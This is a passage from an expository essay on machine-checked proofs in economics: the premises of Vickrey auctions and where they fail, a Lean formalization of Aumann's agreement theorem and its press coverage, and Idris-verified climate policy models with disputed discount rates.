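The same experiments bear on the second premise. The overbidding was the same at all values, whereas a student who enjoyed making a rival pay more would overbid most when holding a low value, with little risk of winning. Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, had already found that prices in sealed-bid second-price auctions stayed too high, while prices in ascending auctions, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, matched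 the theory after a brief period of learning. A student who enjoyed winning would overbid in both. So confusion explains the overbidding better than unusual motives do.

The two auctions are equivalent in theory, because in the ascending auction the last rival drops out at the second-highest value and the winner pays that price. Lange and colleagues model an auction as a rule that turns bids into an outcome, and the rule is the same whether people write their limits down or act on them as the price rises. No one could have predicted from a proof about that rule that students would behave differently in the two auctions.

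It's less clear how far this applies to telecommunications firms, which can hire an economist to explain the theorem. Jouvelot and Gallego Arias suggest that a machine-checked proof could help bidders who don't follow the reasoning, because they could run an independent checker and rely on the result. This would deal with the fourth premise for bidders who trust the checker, as long as the payoff in the formal statement is what they care about.

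### Uncertain values and collusion

The first premise fails whenever bidders have to estimate what the item is worth to them. Suppose an oil field is worth $100 million to anyone who drills it, and five firms estimate its value at $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. If each bids its estimate, the firm with the highest estimate wins, pays $110 million and loses $10 million. Economists call this the winner's curse, which Kagel discusses in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*. A spectrum licence is partly like this, because its value to every firm depends on how much people will spend on phones. The proof is still valid, but a firm that doesn't know v can't follow the advice to bid v.

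The second-price rule helps bidders collude. Suppose three bidders value an item at $100, $90 and $40, and the first two agree that the second will stay out. The price falls from $90 to $40. The agreement needs no enforcement, because the first bidder still bids $100 and the second could win only by paying more than the item is worth to them. In a first-price auction, the first bidder would have to bid just over $40 to profit from the deal, and the second could then break it and win by bidding $45.

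VCG auctions have a worse version of the problem, in which even losers can profit by cooperating. In the example with two items, suppose bidders 2 and 3 value an item at only 0.5 each, while bidder 1 values the pair at 2. If all three bid honestly, bidder 1 gets both items and pays 1. If bidders 2 and 3 both bid 2 instead, they each get an item and pay nothing. Bidder 2 could not profit from this alone, because a bid of 2 against an honest bidder 3 would win an item at a price of 1.5. The theorem about honest bidding therefore still holds, and so does every theorem about the Scala program. The program would correctly compute an outcome in which the seller earns nothing and the items go to the bidders who value them less.

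### New Zealand's spectrum sale

In 1990 New Zealand used second-price auctions to sell broadcasting and mobile licences. The economist John McMillan described the results in *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994). One firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. The gaps embarrassed the government, which later changed to first-price auctions. A student who was the only bidder for a small-town television licence paid nothing. The ForMaRE team had to make a choice about this case of a lone bidder, who also pays zero under the VCG formula.

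These prices don't contradict Vickrey's theorem, which covers each bidder's best choice and who gets the item but implies nothing about revenue. A price close to the winning bid requires a strong second bidder, and some of these licences had none. A reserve price of, say, NZ$1 million on the licence that sold for NZ$5,000 would have brought in 200 times as much without weakening the case for honest bidding. But the seller would have had to set the reserve in advance, and one that is too high leaves a useful licence unsold.

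It was also a mistake to apply the theorem to each licence separately, because the theorem covers one item with a fixed value. New Zealand sold many similar licences at the same time in separate auctions. A firm that needed only one had to choose which to bid for without knowing where its rivals would bid, and the value of each licence to the firm depended on whether it won another.

### Proving theorems about bidders' doubts

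Economists have changed the theory to account for some of these failures. Shengwu Li did so for confusion in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), where he calls a strategy obviously dominant if, from the first point where a person could depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

Honest bidding in a sealed second-price auction fails this test. A bidder who values the item at $100 and bids $100 may lose and gain nothing. Bidding $120 could gain the bidder as much as $100, if the rivals all bid zero. An honest bid would have gained the same $100 against those rivals, but a person sees this only by comparing the two bids with the rivals' bids held fixed.

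In an ascending auction the comparison is easier. At a price of $60, leaving gives zero, while staying until $100 gives zero or more. Above $100, leaving gives zero and staying can only lead to a loss. Planning to leave when the price reaches one's value is therefore obviously dominant. In Li's experiment, groups of four bid for real money, and their bids were closer to their values in the ascending auction than in the sealed one, consistent with the earlier results from Houston.

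Mohammad Akbarpour and Li dealt with the fifth premise in *Credible Auctions* (2020). If the two highest sealed bids are $100 and $70, a dishonest auctioneer can tell the winner that the second bid was $99 and collect an extra $29 without the winner knowing. Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer has no incentive to break the rules in ways that no single bidder could detect. A first-price auction is credible because winners already know what they owe. In an ascending auction, an auctioneer who invents a rival to push up the price may lose the real buyer. They proved that, among auctions designed to maximize revenue, the first-price auction is the only credible one with a single round of sealed bids, and the ascending auction is the only credible one in which honest bidding is a dominant strategy.

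Both theorems have premises of their own. To apply Li's, we must assume that confused people struggle to compare options case by case, rather than make some other kind of mistake. Akbarpour and Li assume the bidders' values are independent and follow the same distribution, and that the auctioneer deals with each bidder privately. If the auctioneer publishes every bid afterwards, the lie about the $99 becomes much riskier, although an accomplice could still submit a false bid.

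Theorists can therefore replace a failed premise, but only with another premise, which should be easier to test or more likely to be true. The Houston students could not be relied on to work out Vickrey's proof for themselves, but after a few rounds they could be expected to stop bidding when the price passed their value. An ascending auction does not help with uncertain values in the same way, since it only lets bidders learn something from when others drop out. It may also make collusion easier, because rivals can watch and punish each other as the price rises.

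### What a regulator gains

The machine check of Vickrey's theorem gives a regulator very little extra confidence. Caminati and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no well-known errors in auction theorems, and that leading theorists worried more about whether the theory covered real auctions. They expected formal methods to have only a second-order effect on auction design, because the most conspicuous failures come from the surrounding market, such as when competitors can threaten each other.

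Such failures can cost enormous sums. Lange and colleagues cite the economist Paul Klemperer, who blamed bad design for the low revenue from some European sales of mobile spectrum in 2000, which raised €20 per head of population when others raised €600.

The verified program is more useful to a regulator than the verified theorem. A spectrum auction happens once, with billions at stake, and a losing firm may sue over how the software chose the winners. The ForMaRE theorems cover all possible bids, including those that nobody would think to test. A regulator could run the actual auction on faster software and check that software against the verified program on small cases.

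The theorems also help when a regulator wants to change the rules. A minister who wants to avoid another NZ$6 sale might propose charging winners the average of the two highest bids. The price would then depend on the winner's own bid, so honest bidding would no longer be a dominant strategy. A reserve price would also prevent such low sales, and honest bidding would remain dominant.

The narrowing view is right that the regulator can skip the derivation and concentrate on five premises, which any economist can read without knowing Isabelle. But the list is short only because somebody extracted the premises from the definitions and added one that the formalization lacks. Checking the premises means finding out how uncertain the firms are about future demand, holding practice auctions with the people who will bid, and asking the antitrust authority whether these firms have colluded before.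 If the bidders are inexperienced, the evidence favours an ascending auction. If the bidders are few and know each other well, the regulator may do better with sealed first-price bids, although this gives up the property that Vickrey proved.

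## Aumann's agreement theorem and the accounting of assumptions

Somebody had to pick out the premises behind Vickrey's theorem by reading the definitions. Writing an argument in Lean can help with part of this work, because anyone can then delete or weaken a hypothesis and run the proof again. If Lean still accepts the proof, the argument didn't need the original hypothesis. If Lean rejects it, a different proof might still work without the hypothesis, so only a counterexample shows that a premise is essential. In 2026 Scott Kominers, an economist at Harvard, and a team at the company Axiom Math applied this method, called assumption accounting, to one of the best-known theorems in economics.

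### The theorem and a four-card example

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, so the two people cannot "agree to disagree". A prior is the set of probabilities a person starts with, and a posterior is a probability after seeing some evidence. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

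Suppose a dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Alice and Bob think each card equally likely. Let E be the event that the card is 1 or 4. Alice learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is a 4. Each person's information divides the cards into cells, which are sets of cards that the person can't tell apart. Alice's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Bob's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Each person's set of cells is called a partition.

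The card is 1. Alice gives E a probability of 1/2, and Bob gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, so they know they disagree. But Bob thinks the card might be 3. If it were 3, Alice would think it might be 4, and she wouldn't know whether Bob's number was 1/3 or 1. So Bob does not know that Alice knows his number, and their disagreement is not common knowledge. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) has a similar example.

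If they talk, the disagreement disappears. Bob announces 1/3, which rules out the 4. Alice then repeats 1/2, which rules out the 3, because with a 3 she would now have said 0. Only cards 1 and 2 remain possible for Bob, so he also moves to 1/2.

Partitions let us check whether a fact is common knowledge in finitely many steps, without following the endless chain of "knows that". The test starts with the true card, adds every card that shares a cell with it in either partition, and repeats this for each added card until there are no more to add. The resulting set, C, is the common-knowledge cell, and a fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds for every card in C. If the true card is 1, Alice's partition adds 2, Bob's adds 3, and Alice's then adds 4. Bob's posterior is not the same for all four cards, so it is not common knowledge.

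The proof of the theorem is short. C consists of whole cells of Alice's partition, A₁ to Aₙ. If her posterior q_A is common knowledge, it is the same in all of them, so under the prior μ

μ(E and Aᵢ) = q_A · μ(Aᵢ) for each i.

Adding these equations gives μ(E and C) = q_A · μ(C), so q_A is μ(E | C), the probability of E given C. C also consists of whole cells of Bob's partition, so the same steps give q_B = μ(E | C), and therefore q_A = q_B.

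Suppose Bob instead learns whether the card is odd or even. His cells are now {1, 3} and {2, 4}, and both he and Alice give E a probability of 1/2 whatever the card is. Their posteriors are common knowledge and equal, as the theorem requires. If the card is 1, though, Alice knows that it is 1 or 2 and Bob knows that it is 1 or 3, so they could be certain of E if they pooled their evidence.

### Doing without a common prior

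Alice's half of the proof uses only her own prior, and Bob's half uses only his. If the priors differ, the same steps give q_A = μ_A(E | C) and q_B = μ_B(E | C). The common prior matters only in the last line, where all it has to supply is

μ_A(E | C) = μ_B(E | C).

In the table, Alice thinks the four cards are equally likely, Bob learns whether the card is odd or even, and C contains all four cards.

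| Bob's prior for cards 1, 2, 3, 4 | Bob's posterior for E | Alice's posterior for E |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10%, 40%, 10%, 40% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 37.5%, 12.5%, 12.5%, 37.5% | 3/4 | 1/2 |

In the second row, Bob thinks even cards are four times as likely as odd ones, but he still agrees with Alice about E. In the third row, the weaker premise fails, and they disagree despite having full common knowledge.

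By Adams's rule, replacing a premise with a weaker one never lowers the guaranteed probability of the conclusion. But this premise is so weak that, given the rest of the setup, it is true exactly when the conclusion is. We could check it for Alice and Bob only by finding out whether they agree about E given C, which is nearly the theorem's conclusion. The assumption of a common prior, by contrast, covers every event, and someone could defend it on general grounds without knowing what E and C are.

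Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, use a premise of intermediate strength. They require two people to assign the same probabilities to all events given the shared cell, but let them differ elsewhere. They also drop the assumptions that information forms a partition and that the events people learn have positive probability. They did not use a proof assistant.

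The short proof divides by μ(C), so it needs C to have positive probability, an assumption that is easy to overlook. Yang and Brandenburger give an example in which people learn something they had thought impossible. Alice and Bob have the same prior and start out certain that the state is d, but it is really b. Alice learns that it is b or c and becomes certain of b, while Bob learns only that it is not d and becomes certain of c. Each is then certain that they disagree, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on.

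In Lean, the list of premises can omit this one. If an author defines a posterior as a plain ratio, Lean's convention that dividing by zero gives zero makes both posteriors zero whenever μ(C) is zero. The theorem then needs no condition on μ(C), just as Langmuir's formula needed none on S + A.

### Nearly common knowledge

*Agree to Disagree*, Axiom Math's code for the paper *We Can't Agree to Disagree, Formally*, covers Aumann's theorem and a second theorem that replaces common knowledge with common p-belief, which requires people only to be nearly sure. The company's AI system, AxiomProver, proved both, and the team tidied the proof of Aumann's theorem by hand.

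Common p-belief means that the true state lies in a set C throughout which both people give C a probability of at least p and have posteriors q_A and q_B. With a common prior μ, the averaging argument still nearly works. Let x be μ(E | C), and combine all of Alice's cells that overlap C. At least a fraction p of their total probability lies inside C, so q_A is an average of x, with a weight of at least p, and some other number between 0 and 1. This puts q_A between px and px + (1 − p). The same argument applies to q_B, so the two posteriors differ by at most 1 − p. This bound is five percentage points when p is 0.95 and zero when p is 1, which is Aumann's theorem.

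*Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) credits this generalization to Monderer, Samet and Neeman, and *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for another way of weakening common knowledge. These results matter because people rarely have perfect common knowledge of anything, so a theorem that failed at p = 0.999 would be useless to them.

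### Was the proof broken?

Most people who heard about the formalization heard that it had found a mistake. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that Axiom's system had flagged an assumption that Aumann stated but never proved. But such an assumption is a premise, and every theorem about the world has premises. The article doesn't identify the assumption, a step that fails, or a case in which the theorem is false. When Kominers asked his colleagues about the gap, they told him that it made sense and that Aumann knew about it.

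Fortune later revised the article. The new version, *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years* (Lichtenberg, 2026), drops "broken" from the headline and quotes Kominers explaining that the proof "was implicitly relying on more than people realized". Both versions wrongly state that nobody had proved the theorem mathematically until Axiom did. The argument above takes a few lines, and *Game Theory* had a proof in an appendix years earlier.

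The Higgs theorem had a counterexample. The team published a Lean proof of Aumann's theorem. Carina Hong, Axiom's chief executive, quoted a Lean users' saying to Fortune, that a proof is wrong if it cannot be formalized. But Lean also rejects a correct argument that leaves out background readers normally supply, so an error message is weak evidence of a mistake.

Kominers's milder claim is reasonable, because the usual one-sentence version of the theorem doesn't mention partitions or positive probabilities, and the proof uses both. Fortune's report that nobody had examined these foundations is much less plausible. For example, Green (2010) pointed out in *Events Concerning Knowledge* that the theorem does not apply when a partition has uncountably many cells, because the event that somebody knows a fact may then have no well-defined probability.

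### "What do you think we learned?"

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about the Lean proof on his blog, in *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, after hearing a talk on it at an anniversary workshop in Paris. One reader, Michael Frank Martin, commented that the proof had brought out some of the theorem's implicit assumptions. Aaronson asked what it had taught anyone that was not already well known. He wrote that economists had understood for half a century that the theorem requires a common prior, and that they had not needed Lean to understand it.

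Martin replied that the new part was showing that the theorem needs less than a common prior. The formalization had reduced that assumption to one equality, μ₁(E | C) = μ₂(E | C). He then asked whether people had already understood this too.

To a large extent they had. Yang and Brandenburger cite work from 1999 and 2013 that weakened the common prior assumption, and *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* describes the search for the theorem's necessary assumptions as the literature's main concern. Anyone who writes out the proof with two priors can also see the equality in its last line. Aaronson therefore has the stronger argument on the mathematics. Lean adds assurance that the proof uses no further hypothesis, which is more useful for a hundred-page proof, where nobody can see the first and last lines at the same time.

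### Sharing a prior without knowing it

Earlier in the same thread, another reader had asked Aaronson whether two people could follow the theorem's recipe and reach agreement on, say, the chance of rain. He answered that it would work if they shared a prior, were perfectly honest and rational, knew all that about each other, knew that they knew it, and so on forever. This is a longer list than "a common prior", and the philosopher Harvey Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, argues that the additions are strong assumptions. He names four things that Aumann's proof requires people to know in common:

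- which prior they share;
- that each of them updates it by the standard rule of conditional probability;
- that anyone who knows something knows that they know it;
- that each of them updates only on true information.

Lederman weakens these assumptions one at a time and constructs cases in which people still disagree even though they have common knowledge of each other's posteriors. In every case, the people share a prior, update correctly, know what they know and have only true information, but they lack common knowledge that they do.

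The four cards illustrate the first assumption if we let the state describe Alice's prior as well as the card. Alice again learns whether the card is low or high, and Bob learns whether it is odd or even. Bob's prior for states 1 to 4 is always 3/8, 1/8, 3/8, 1/8. Alice has the same prior as Bob in states 1 and 2, but in states 3 and 4 hers is 3/8, 1/8, 1/8, 3/8. Her posterior for E is then 3/4 in every state and his is 1/2 in every state, so both posteriors are common knowledge. In state 1 they have the same prior and still disagree. Bob can't tell state 1 from state 3, so he doesn't know that Alice shares his prior. The proof fails at the step that adds up Alice's cells, because she no longer uses the same μ in both.

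Assumption accounting could easily miss the assumption that the prior is the same in every state. A formal theorem that introduces the prior as one fixed function assumes this without listing it as a hypothesis. Martin's version has two priors, but each is still fixed. Deleting hypotheses one by one would leave the assumption in place, because it is part of the theorem's framework. Lederman exposed it by choosing a wider framework in which priors can vary from state to state, and a person had to think of doing that.

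His longer list changes what we can conclude from real disagreements. Scientists who have argued in print for decades know each other's opinions well and still differ. The economist Stephen Morris called this perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors, because such public disagreement would be impossible if people had them. Aaronson reasoned similarly in *The Complexity of Agreement*. He found that the amount of communication needed is not a major barrier to agreement, and concluded that attention should return to where differences in priors come from. But a false conclusion shows only that at least one premise is false. If Lederman is right, the scientists may share a prior and merely be unsure whether their opponents share it or weigh evidence properly.

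### Verified theory in antitrust cases

Axiom announced the Aumann result as the first from EconLib, a planned public library of economic theory in Lean (a separate project from EconCSLib). Kominers, who leads it with Axiom's team, told Lichtenberg that it could matter in antitrust law. He said that lawyers in merger cases often argue about the models behind the statistics in the official merger guidelines, and he hopes that formal tools will clarify what model of the world an expert is assuming before choosing a statistic.

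Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), uses Lean and would welcome such a library. But in remarks to Fortune, reprinted in ICLE's *Brian Albrecht on AI, EconLib, and the Future of Economic Theory*, he said that the big antitrust disputes "aren't about proving results in a model" but about which products belong in a market and which firms compete in it. He said the two sides in the Google search appeal were arguing over what the words of an earlier decision against Microsoft meant.

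The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares in per cent, shows how much can depend on this. When firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab. Suppose two organic supermarket chains each have 40% of the sales of organic supermarkets, and a third has 20%. A merger of the first two raises the index by 3,200, to 6,800. The US guidelines of 2023 presume harm when a merger raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800, and this merger meets both conditions. If ordinary supermarkets belong to the same market, the merging chains might have only 2% each, and the index would rise by 8. Nobody disputes the algebra, but to choose between the two market definitions, a court has to decide where shoppers would go if organic prices rose.

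Kominers's point applies one step later, when an expert infers higher prices from a higher index. In Cournot's model, where firms choose how much to produce, the average markup is proportional to the index. In Bertrand's, where firms with equal costs sell identical goods and compete on price, two firms are enough to push the price down to cost, however concentrated the market is. An expert who had to supply a checked derivation would have to state which model it used, and the other side could attack that choice directly. This would be an improvement in some cases, but it would not help resolve the disputes that Albrecht describes. None of this depends on Aumann's theorem. The first version of the Fortune article listed the merger guidelines among the things built on that theorem, but the revision removed them.

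### A trust assumption with a counterexample

*Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, a small 2026 project, suggests how authors could present a doubtful premise so that readers can find and test it. The project, whose automatic test of axioms came up earlier, concerns games like the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between waiting for a stag and chasing hares. If both wait, they catch the stag, which is worth 4 to each. If both chase hares, each gets 2. If only one waits, he gets nothing and the other gets 3. Both do best by cooperating, but only if each trusts the other to wait.

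The project adds a binding commitment. Each player attests "cooperate" or "defect" to a program, which then controls the moves. Suppose the program makes everyone cooperate if all players attest "cooperate", and makes everyone defect otherwise. If the other hunter attests "cooperate", doing the same earns 4 instead of 2. If the other attests "defect", both choices earn 2. Attesting "cooperate" is therefore weakly dominant, like an honest bid in a second-price auction. The Lean proof covers any number of players and unequal payoffs, provided the payoffs have the stag hunt's ordering.

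All of this assumes that an attestation faithfully reflects what the player will do. The project states this premise in a single Lean structure, `TrustedOracle`, with an explicit definition of truthfulness. It then gives one example that meets the definition, which shows that the premise can be satisfied, and one that provably doesn't, which shows that the premise rules something out. Unlike some of Douglas's early postulates, the premise is therefore not vacuous. The closely related *Lean-Verified Handshake* applies the same construction to AI agents that cannot read each other's source code.

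One counterexample shows that the premise excludes some attestations, but not that it excludes every kind a user should worry about. The premise also requires every attestation to be true. If a partner attests "cooperate" and then chases hares, the honest hunter gets 0 instead of 2, so cooperating is no longer dominant. With these payoffs, cooperating would still be better on average if fewer than half of such attestations were false, since at exactly half it yields 4 × 0.5 = 2, the same as chasing hares. Anyone using the program therefore needs to estimate how often attestations are false, which would require testing the service that issues them.

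## Climate policy: verified optimization with disputed values

Climate policy depends on facts about carbon, costs and technology, but also on value premises that no test can settle, such as how much a government should care about people who will be alive in the 2120s. Nicola Botta of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research has worked for more than a decade with Patrik Jansson, Cezar Ionescu, Nuria Brede and others on a theory of policy decisions. They write it in Idris, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. Their program computes a policy, and Idris checks a proof that no other policy scores higher by the standard the user has chosen.

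### Working backwards from the last decision

*Sequential Decision Problems, Dependent Types and Generic Solutions* (Botta, Jansson and colleagues, 2017) deals with problems in which someone makes a fixed number of decisions in sequence. The user describes the possible states of the world, the options (called controls) available in each state, the possible next states after each choice, and the reward for each step. If a choice can turn out in several ways, the user also supplies a measure, a rule for reducing the possible rewards to one number. A cautious user might choose a measure that takes the worst possible reward.

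A policy assigns a control to every possible state. The task is to find a sequence of policies, one for each step, with the highest measured total reward.

*On the Correctness of Monadic Backward Induction* (Brede and Botta, 2020) gives a toy climate problem with two states, Good and Bad, and two levels of emissions.

| State now | Emissions | Possible next states, with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Low | Good (3) |
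| Good | High | Good (2) or Bad (0) |
| Bad | Low | Good (3) or Bad (1) |
| Bad | High | Bad (0) |

Suppose there are two decisions to make and policies are judged by their worst case. Backward induction begins with the last decision. In the Good state, low emissions guarantee 3 and high emissions might yield 0. In the Bad state, low emissions yield at least 1 and high emissions yield 0. Low emissions are therefore best in both states, and the last decision is worth 3 in the Good state and 1 in the Bad state.

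For the first decision, we add those values to the first step's rewards.

| State now | Low emissions | High emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 + 3 = 6 | worse of 2 + 3 and 0 + 1, which is 1 |
| Bad | worse of 3 + 3 and 1 + 1, which is 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Low emissions again come out as the best choice. Backward induction also avoids comparing every sequence of policies. This problem has four possible policies for each step, so ten steps allow over a million sequences, but the method evaluates only 40 combinations of step, state and control.

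It relies on Bellman's principle. If a sequence of policies is optimal for the remaining steps, putting the best first policy in front of it gives an optimal longer sequence. Botta and colleagues proved this principle in Idris for a very general class of problems. A user who specifies a particular problem gets a program and a proof about that program, and a mistake that breaks a required property shows up as an error in the proof.

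Writing the proof also exposed the assumption that the decision maker always has an option left. A policy can lead to a state with no options, which makes the remaining steps impossible. Informal derivations often overlook this, but the proof had to define which states allow enough further steps and which states the decision maker can reach before Idris would accept it.

In *Contributions to a computational theory of policy advice and avoidability*, Botta, Jansson and Ionescu used the same approach to define when a future state is avoidable, and gave a general procedure for checking whether it is. In the toy problem, keeping emissions low guarantees that a world in the Good state avoids the Bad one, but a world already in the Bad state may remain there whatever policy it follows.

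### A correct proof about the wrong total

The 2017 proof concerned a value that the program computes in stages. The program measures the possible results of the last decision, adds the reward from the step before, measures again, and so on back to the start. A policymaker presumably wants a simpler value, found by adding up the rewards along each possible course of events and measuring the totals once. Brede and Botta showed that these two values can differ.

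Suppose the measure is a plain average, and a government is choosing between an uncertain plan and one that is certain to total 1.9. After one step of the uncertain plan, the world will be in situation A, which leads to a total of 1, or in situation B, which leads to 2 or 3. These three possible totals average 2, so the uncertain plan is the better choice. But backward induction first averages 2 and 3 to get 2.5 for situation B, then averages 2.5 with 1 to get 1.75, and so picks the certain plan.

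The staged calculation treats A and B as equally likely, while the single average treats the three final totals as equally likely. A list of outcomes without probabilities doesn't show which is right.

Brede and Botta found three conditions under which the two values always agree:

- The measure of a single certain outcome is that outcome.
- Measuring in stages gives the same result as measuring all the outcomes at once.
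- Adding a fixed reward to every outcome and then measuring gives the same result as measuring first and then adding the reward.

The plain average fails the second condition. The sum fails the third, because adding 1 to each of five outcomes raises their sum by 5. In the toy problem, starting in Good and choosing high, then low, then high emissions gives five possible totals: 7, 5, 5, 3 and 1. They sum to 21, but the staged calculation gives 13.

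The earlier framework allowed both measures because it required only that a measure never fall when outcomes improve. The worst case, the best case and the expected value (an average weighted by stated probabilities) satisfy all three new conditions. Idris has checked the proof that backward induction maximizes the total a policymaker wants when a measure meets these conditions.

The kernel could not have detected this problem, because the 2017 proof had no invalid step. Its definition of "value" differed from the textbook definition used to judge a policy. The difference was easy to miss because the two definitions agree in the standard case with probabilities.

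Another weakness of the rule about improving outcomes was that it excluded too little, as some of Douglas's early postulates did. Jansson, Botta and Richter (2025), in *Optimization under uncertainty*, point out that a measure satisfies the rule even if it gives every set of outcomes the same score. If the outcomes are costs, such a measure treats 3, 2 and 2 as no worse than 1, 1 and 0. They propose that a measure must give one set a strictly lower cost than another whenever every outcome in the first is better than every outcome in the second. They support this rule with thousands of random tests but have not yet proved that it is exactly the right one.

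### Two studies of emissions

In *The impact of uncertainty on optimal emission policies* (2018), Botta, Jansson and Ionescu applied the framework to a simplified emissions problem with three sources of uncertainty. The most important was whether governments would carry out their decisions. Accounting for it favoured earlier cuts and made waiting for better technology a mistake. Uncertainty about what happens after cumulative emissions cross a critical threshold made early cuts somewhat less rewarding.

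Botta, Brede and colleagues (2023), in *Responsibility Under Uncertainty*, asked which climate decisions matter most. Their model has eight states, depending on whether a green transition has started, whether the economy is strong or weak, and whether the world is already committed to severe climate damage. Each decade, a single global decision maker chooses to start the transition or delay it. Nobody can reverse a transition once it has started. The model needs twelve probabilities, which the authors chose as plausible illustrations:

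- Each decision, to start or to delay, takes effect 90% of the time.
- Starting the transition leaves a strong economy weak 70% of the time and a weak one weak 90% of the time.
- In other decades, a strong economy stays strong 70% of the time and a weak one stays weak 70% of the time.
- The chance of becoming committed to severe damage is 10% in any decade with a transition under way. Without one, it is 30% in the first decade and 70% in later ones.

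A decade scores one if it ends with a strong economy and no commitment to severe damage, and zero otherwise. The measure is the expected value of this score.

The first step is easy to check by hand. From a strong, uncommitted economy, a decision to start succeeds 90% of the time, and the chance of then earning the point is 0.3 × 0.9. If the decision fails, the chance is 0.7 × 0.7. The expected reward is 0.9 × 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.292. Delaying gives 0.468, so delaying is better for anyone who looks only one decade ahead. It is still better for anyone who looks two decades ahead, but starting is best over three decades or more.

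The score for how much a decision matters is the difference in value between the best and worst choices, divided by the value of the best, assuming the best choices are made afterwards. Over seven decades, the first decision scores 0.173. If a decision to start takes effect only 60% of the time, the first decision scores 0.199, and if it always takes effect, 0.155. So in this model a government cannot excuse delay by arguing that its efforts may well fail.

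The same decision scores 0.567 if the world faces it a decade later. This less welcome result seems to suggest that today's choice matters less than the next generation's. Much of the difference comes from the assumption that delay becomes far more dangerous after the first decade. The paper also notes that the next generation may not face that decision, because the world may no longer be in the same state, and adds that this is especially likely if the present generation chooses to delay. The paper's own probabilities imply the reverse, since the chance of still being in that state is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 44%, after a decision to delay, and only 5% after a decision to start. The program's verification ensures that the scores are computed correctly but doesn't cover the paper's explanation of them.

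### A dollar of damage in 100 years

The 2023 model gives a point earned in the seventh decade the same weight as one earned in the first. Economists usually discount later benefits, and the framework lets the user do this by defining the total as this decade's reward plus β times the value of what follows, where β is between 0 and 1. The expected value still satisfies all three conditions, so the proof applies to every discount rate and gives no reason to prefer one.

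The usual way to choose a rate is a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. Suppose an extra dollar is worth c^(−η) to a person who consumes c dollars a year, so that it matters less to richer people. If η is 1, it matters half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. When consumption grows at a rate g, an extra dollar in t years is worth e^(−ηgt) times as much as one today. If we also discount the welfare of later people at a rate δ, simply because they live later, this becomes e^(−(δ + ηg)t). The discount rate is therefore

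r = δ + ηg

Nobody disputes this derivation, and a proof assistant could easily check it. The dispute is about what to put into it. Nicholas Stern's review for the British government in 2006 and William Nordhaus's work from about the same time used roughly these figures:

| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of $1 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 25 cents |
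| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | half a cent |

The same damage counts about fifty times as much under Stern's rate as under Nordhaus's. Replacing only Stern's δ with Nordhaus's would reduce the 25 cents to about 6 cents.

Growth is a forecast, so we will eventually learn whose estimate was closer. δ is harder to classify. Stern treated it as an ethical question and argued that being born later does not make a person less important, so his δ of 0.1% allows only for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus wanted his model to match the returns people actually earn on investments, so his choice is partly an observation about markets. His later models use lower rates, but classifying δ as either a value or a fact still means taking a side in the dispute.

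Adams's rule for passing doubt from premises to conclusion doesn't help much here, because it requires a probability that each premise is false. A reviewer might be 80% sure of a growth forecast, but it is unclear what it would mean to be 80% sure that δ is 0.1%.

If we add discounting to the 2023 model, the verified method recommends different policies. The table shows the expected total over seven decades.

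| Annual discount rate | Start now | Delay now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.02 | 1.67 | Start |
| 1.4% | 1.42 | 1.23 | Start |
| 5.5% | 0.71 | 0.73 | Delay |

At 5.5%, delay stays ahead however many decades we include. The same theorem certifies the policy in each row as optimal.

These figures treat the points as money. If the points measure welfare instead, they should be discounted only at δ, and Nordhaus's δ of 1.5% favours starting now. So somebody has to decide what a point measures before choosing a rate, because the model's description of a good decade doesn't specify it.

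### Damage, risk and official prices

Models that compare costs and benefits in money also need a damage function, which gives the share of income lost at each level of warming. *Temperature targets* says this function is one of the most important parts of these models and that economists know very little about it. In the 2023 version of Nordhaus's model, the loss grows with the square of the temperature rise and is about 3% of world output at 3°C. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a function that gives almost the same loss at 3°C but a loss of 50% at 6°C, where Nordhaus's gives about 12%. Nobody has observed a modern economy at 6°C, so we cannot use data from today's climate to determine which is right.

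*Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report* (2015) ranked policies by several decision rules and found that preferences about uncertainty affected the ranking as much as the choice of discount factor. The 2023 study used expected value, which suits someone who is neutral about risk. A government that mainly wants to avoid catastrophe would choose a different measure, such as the worst case.

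Botta, Jansson and Richter (2026), in *Pareto climate economics*, argue that pessimism and optimism can polarize a society. They assume that the results of moderate spending are the hardest to predict. For example, damage might be 90–100 with minimal spending, 20–90 with moderate spending, and 5–20 with maximal spending. A pessimist looks at the worst case, which moderate spending reduces by only 10, and so prefers to do almost nothing or almost everything. An optimist looks at the best case, which moderate spending reduces by 70, and is content with moderate spending.

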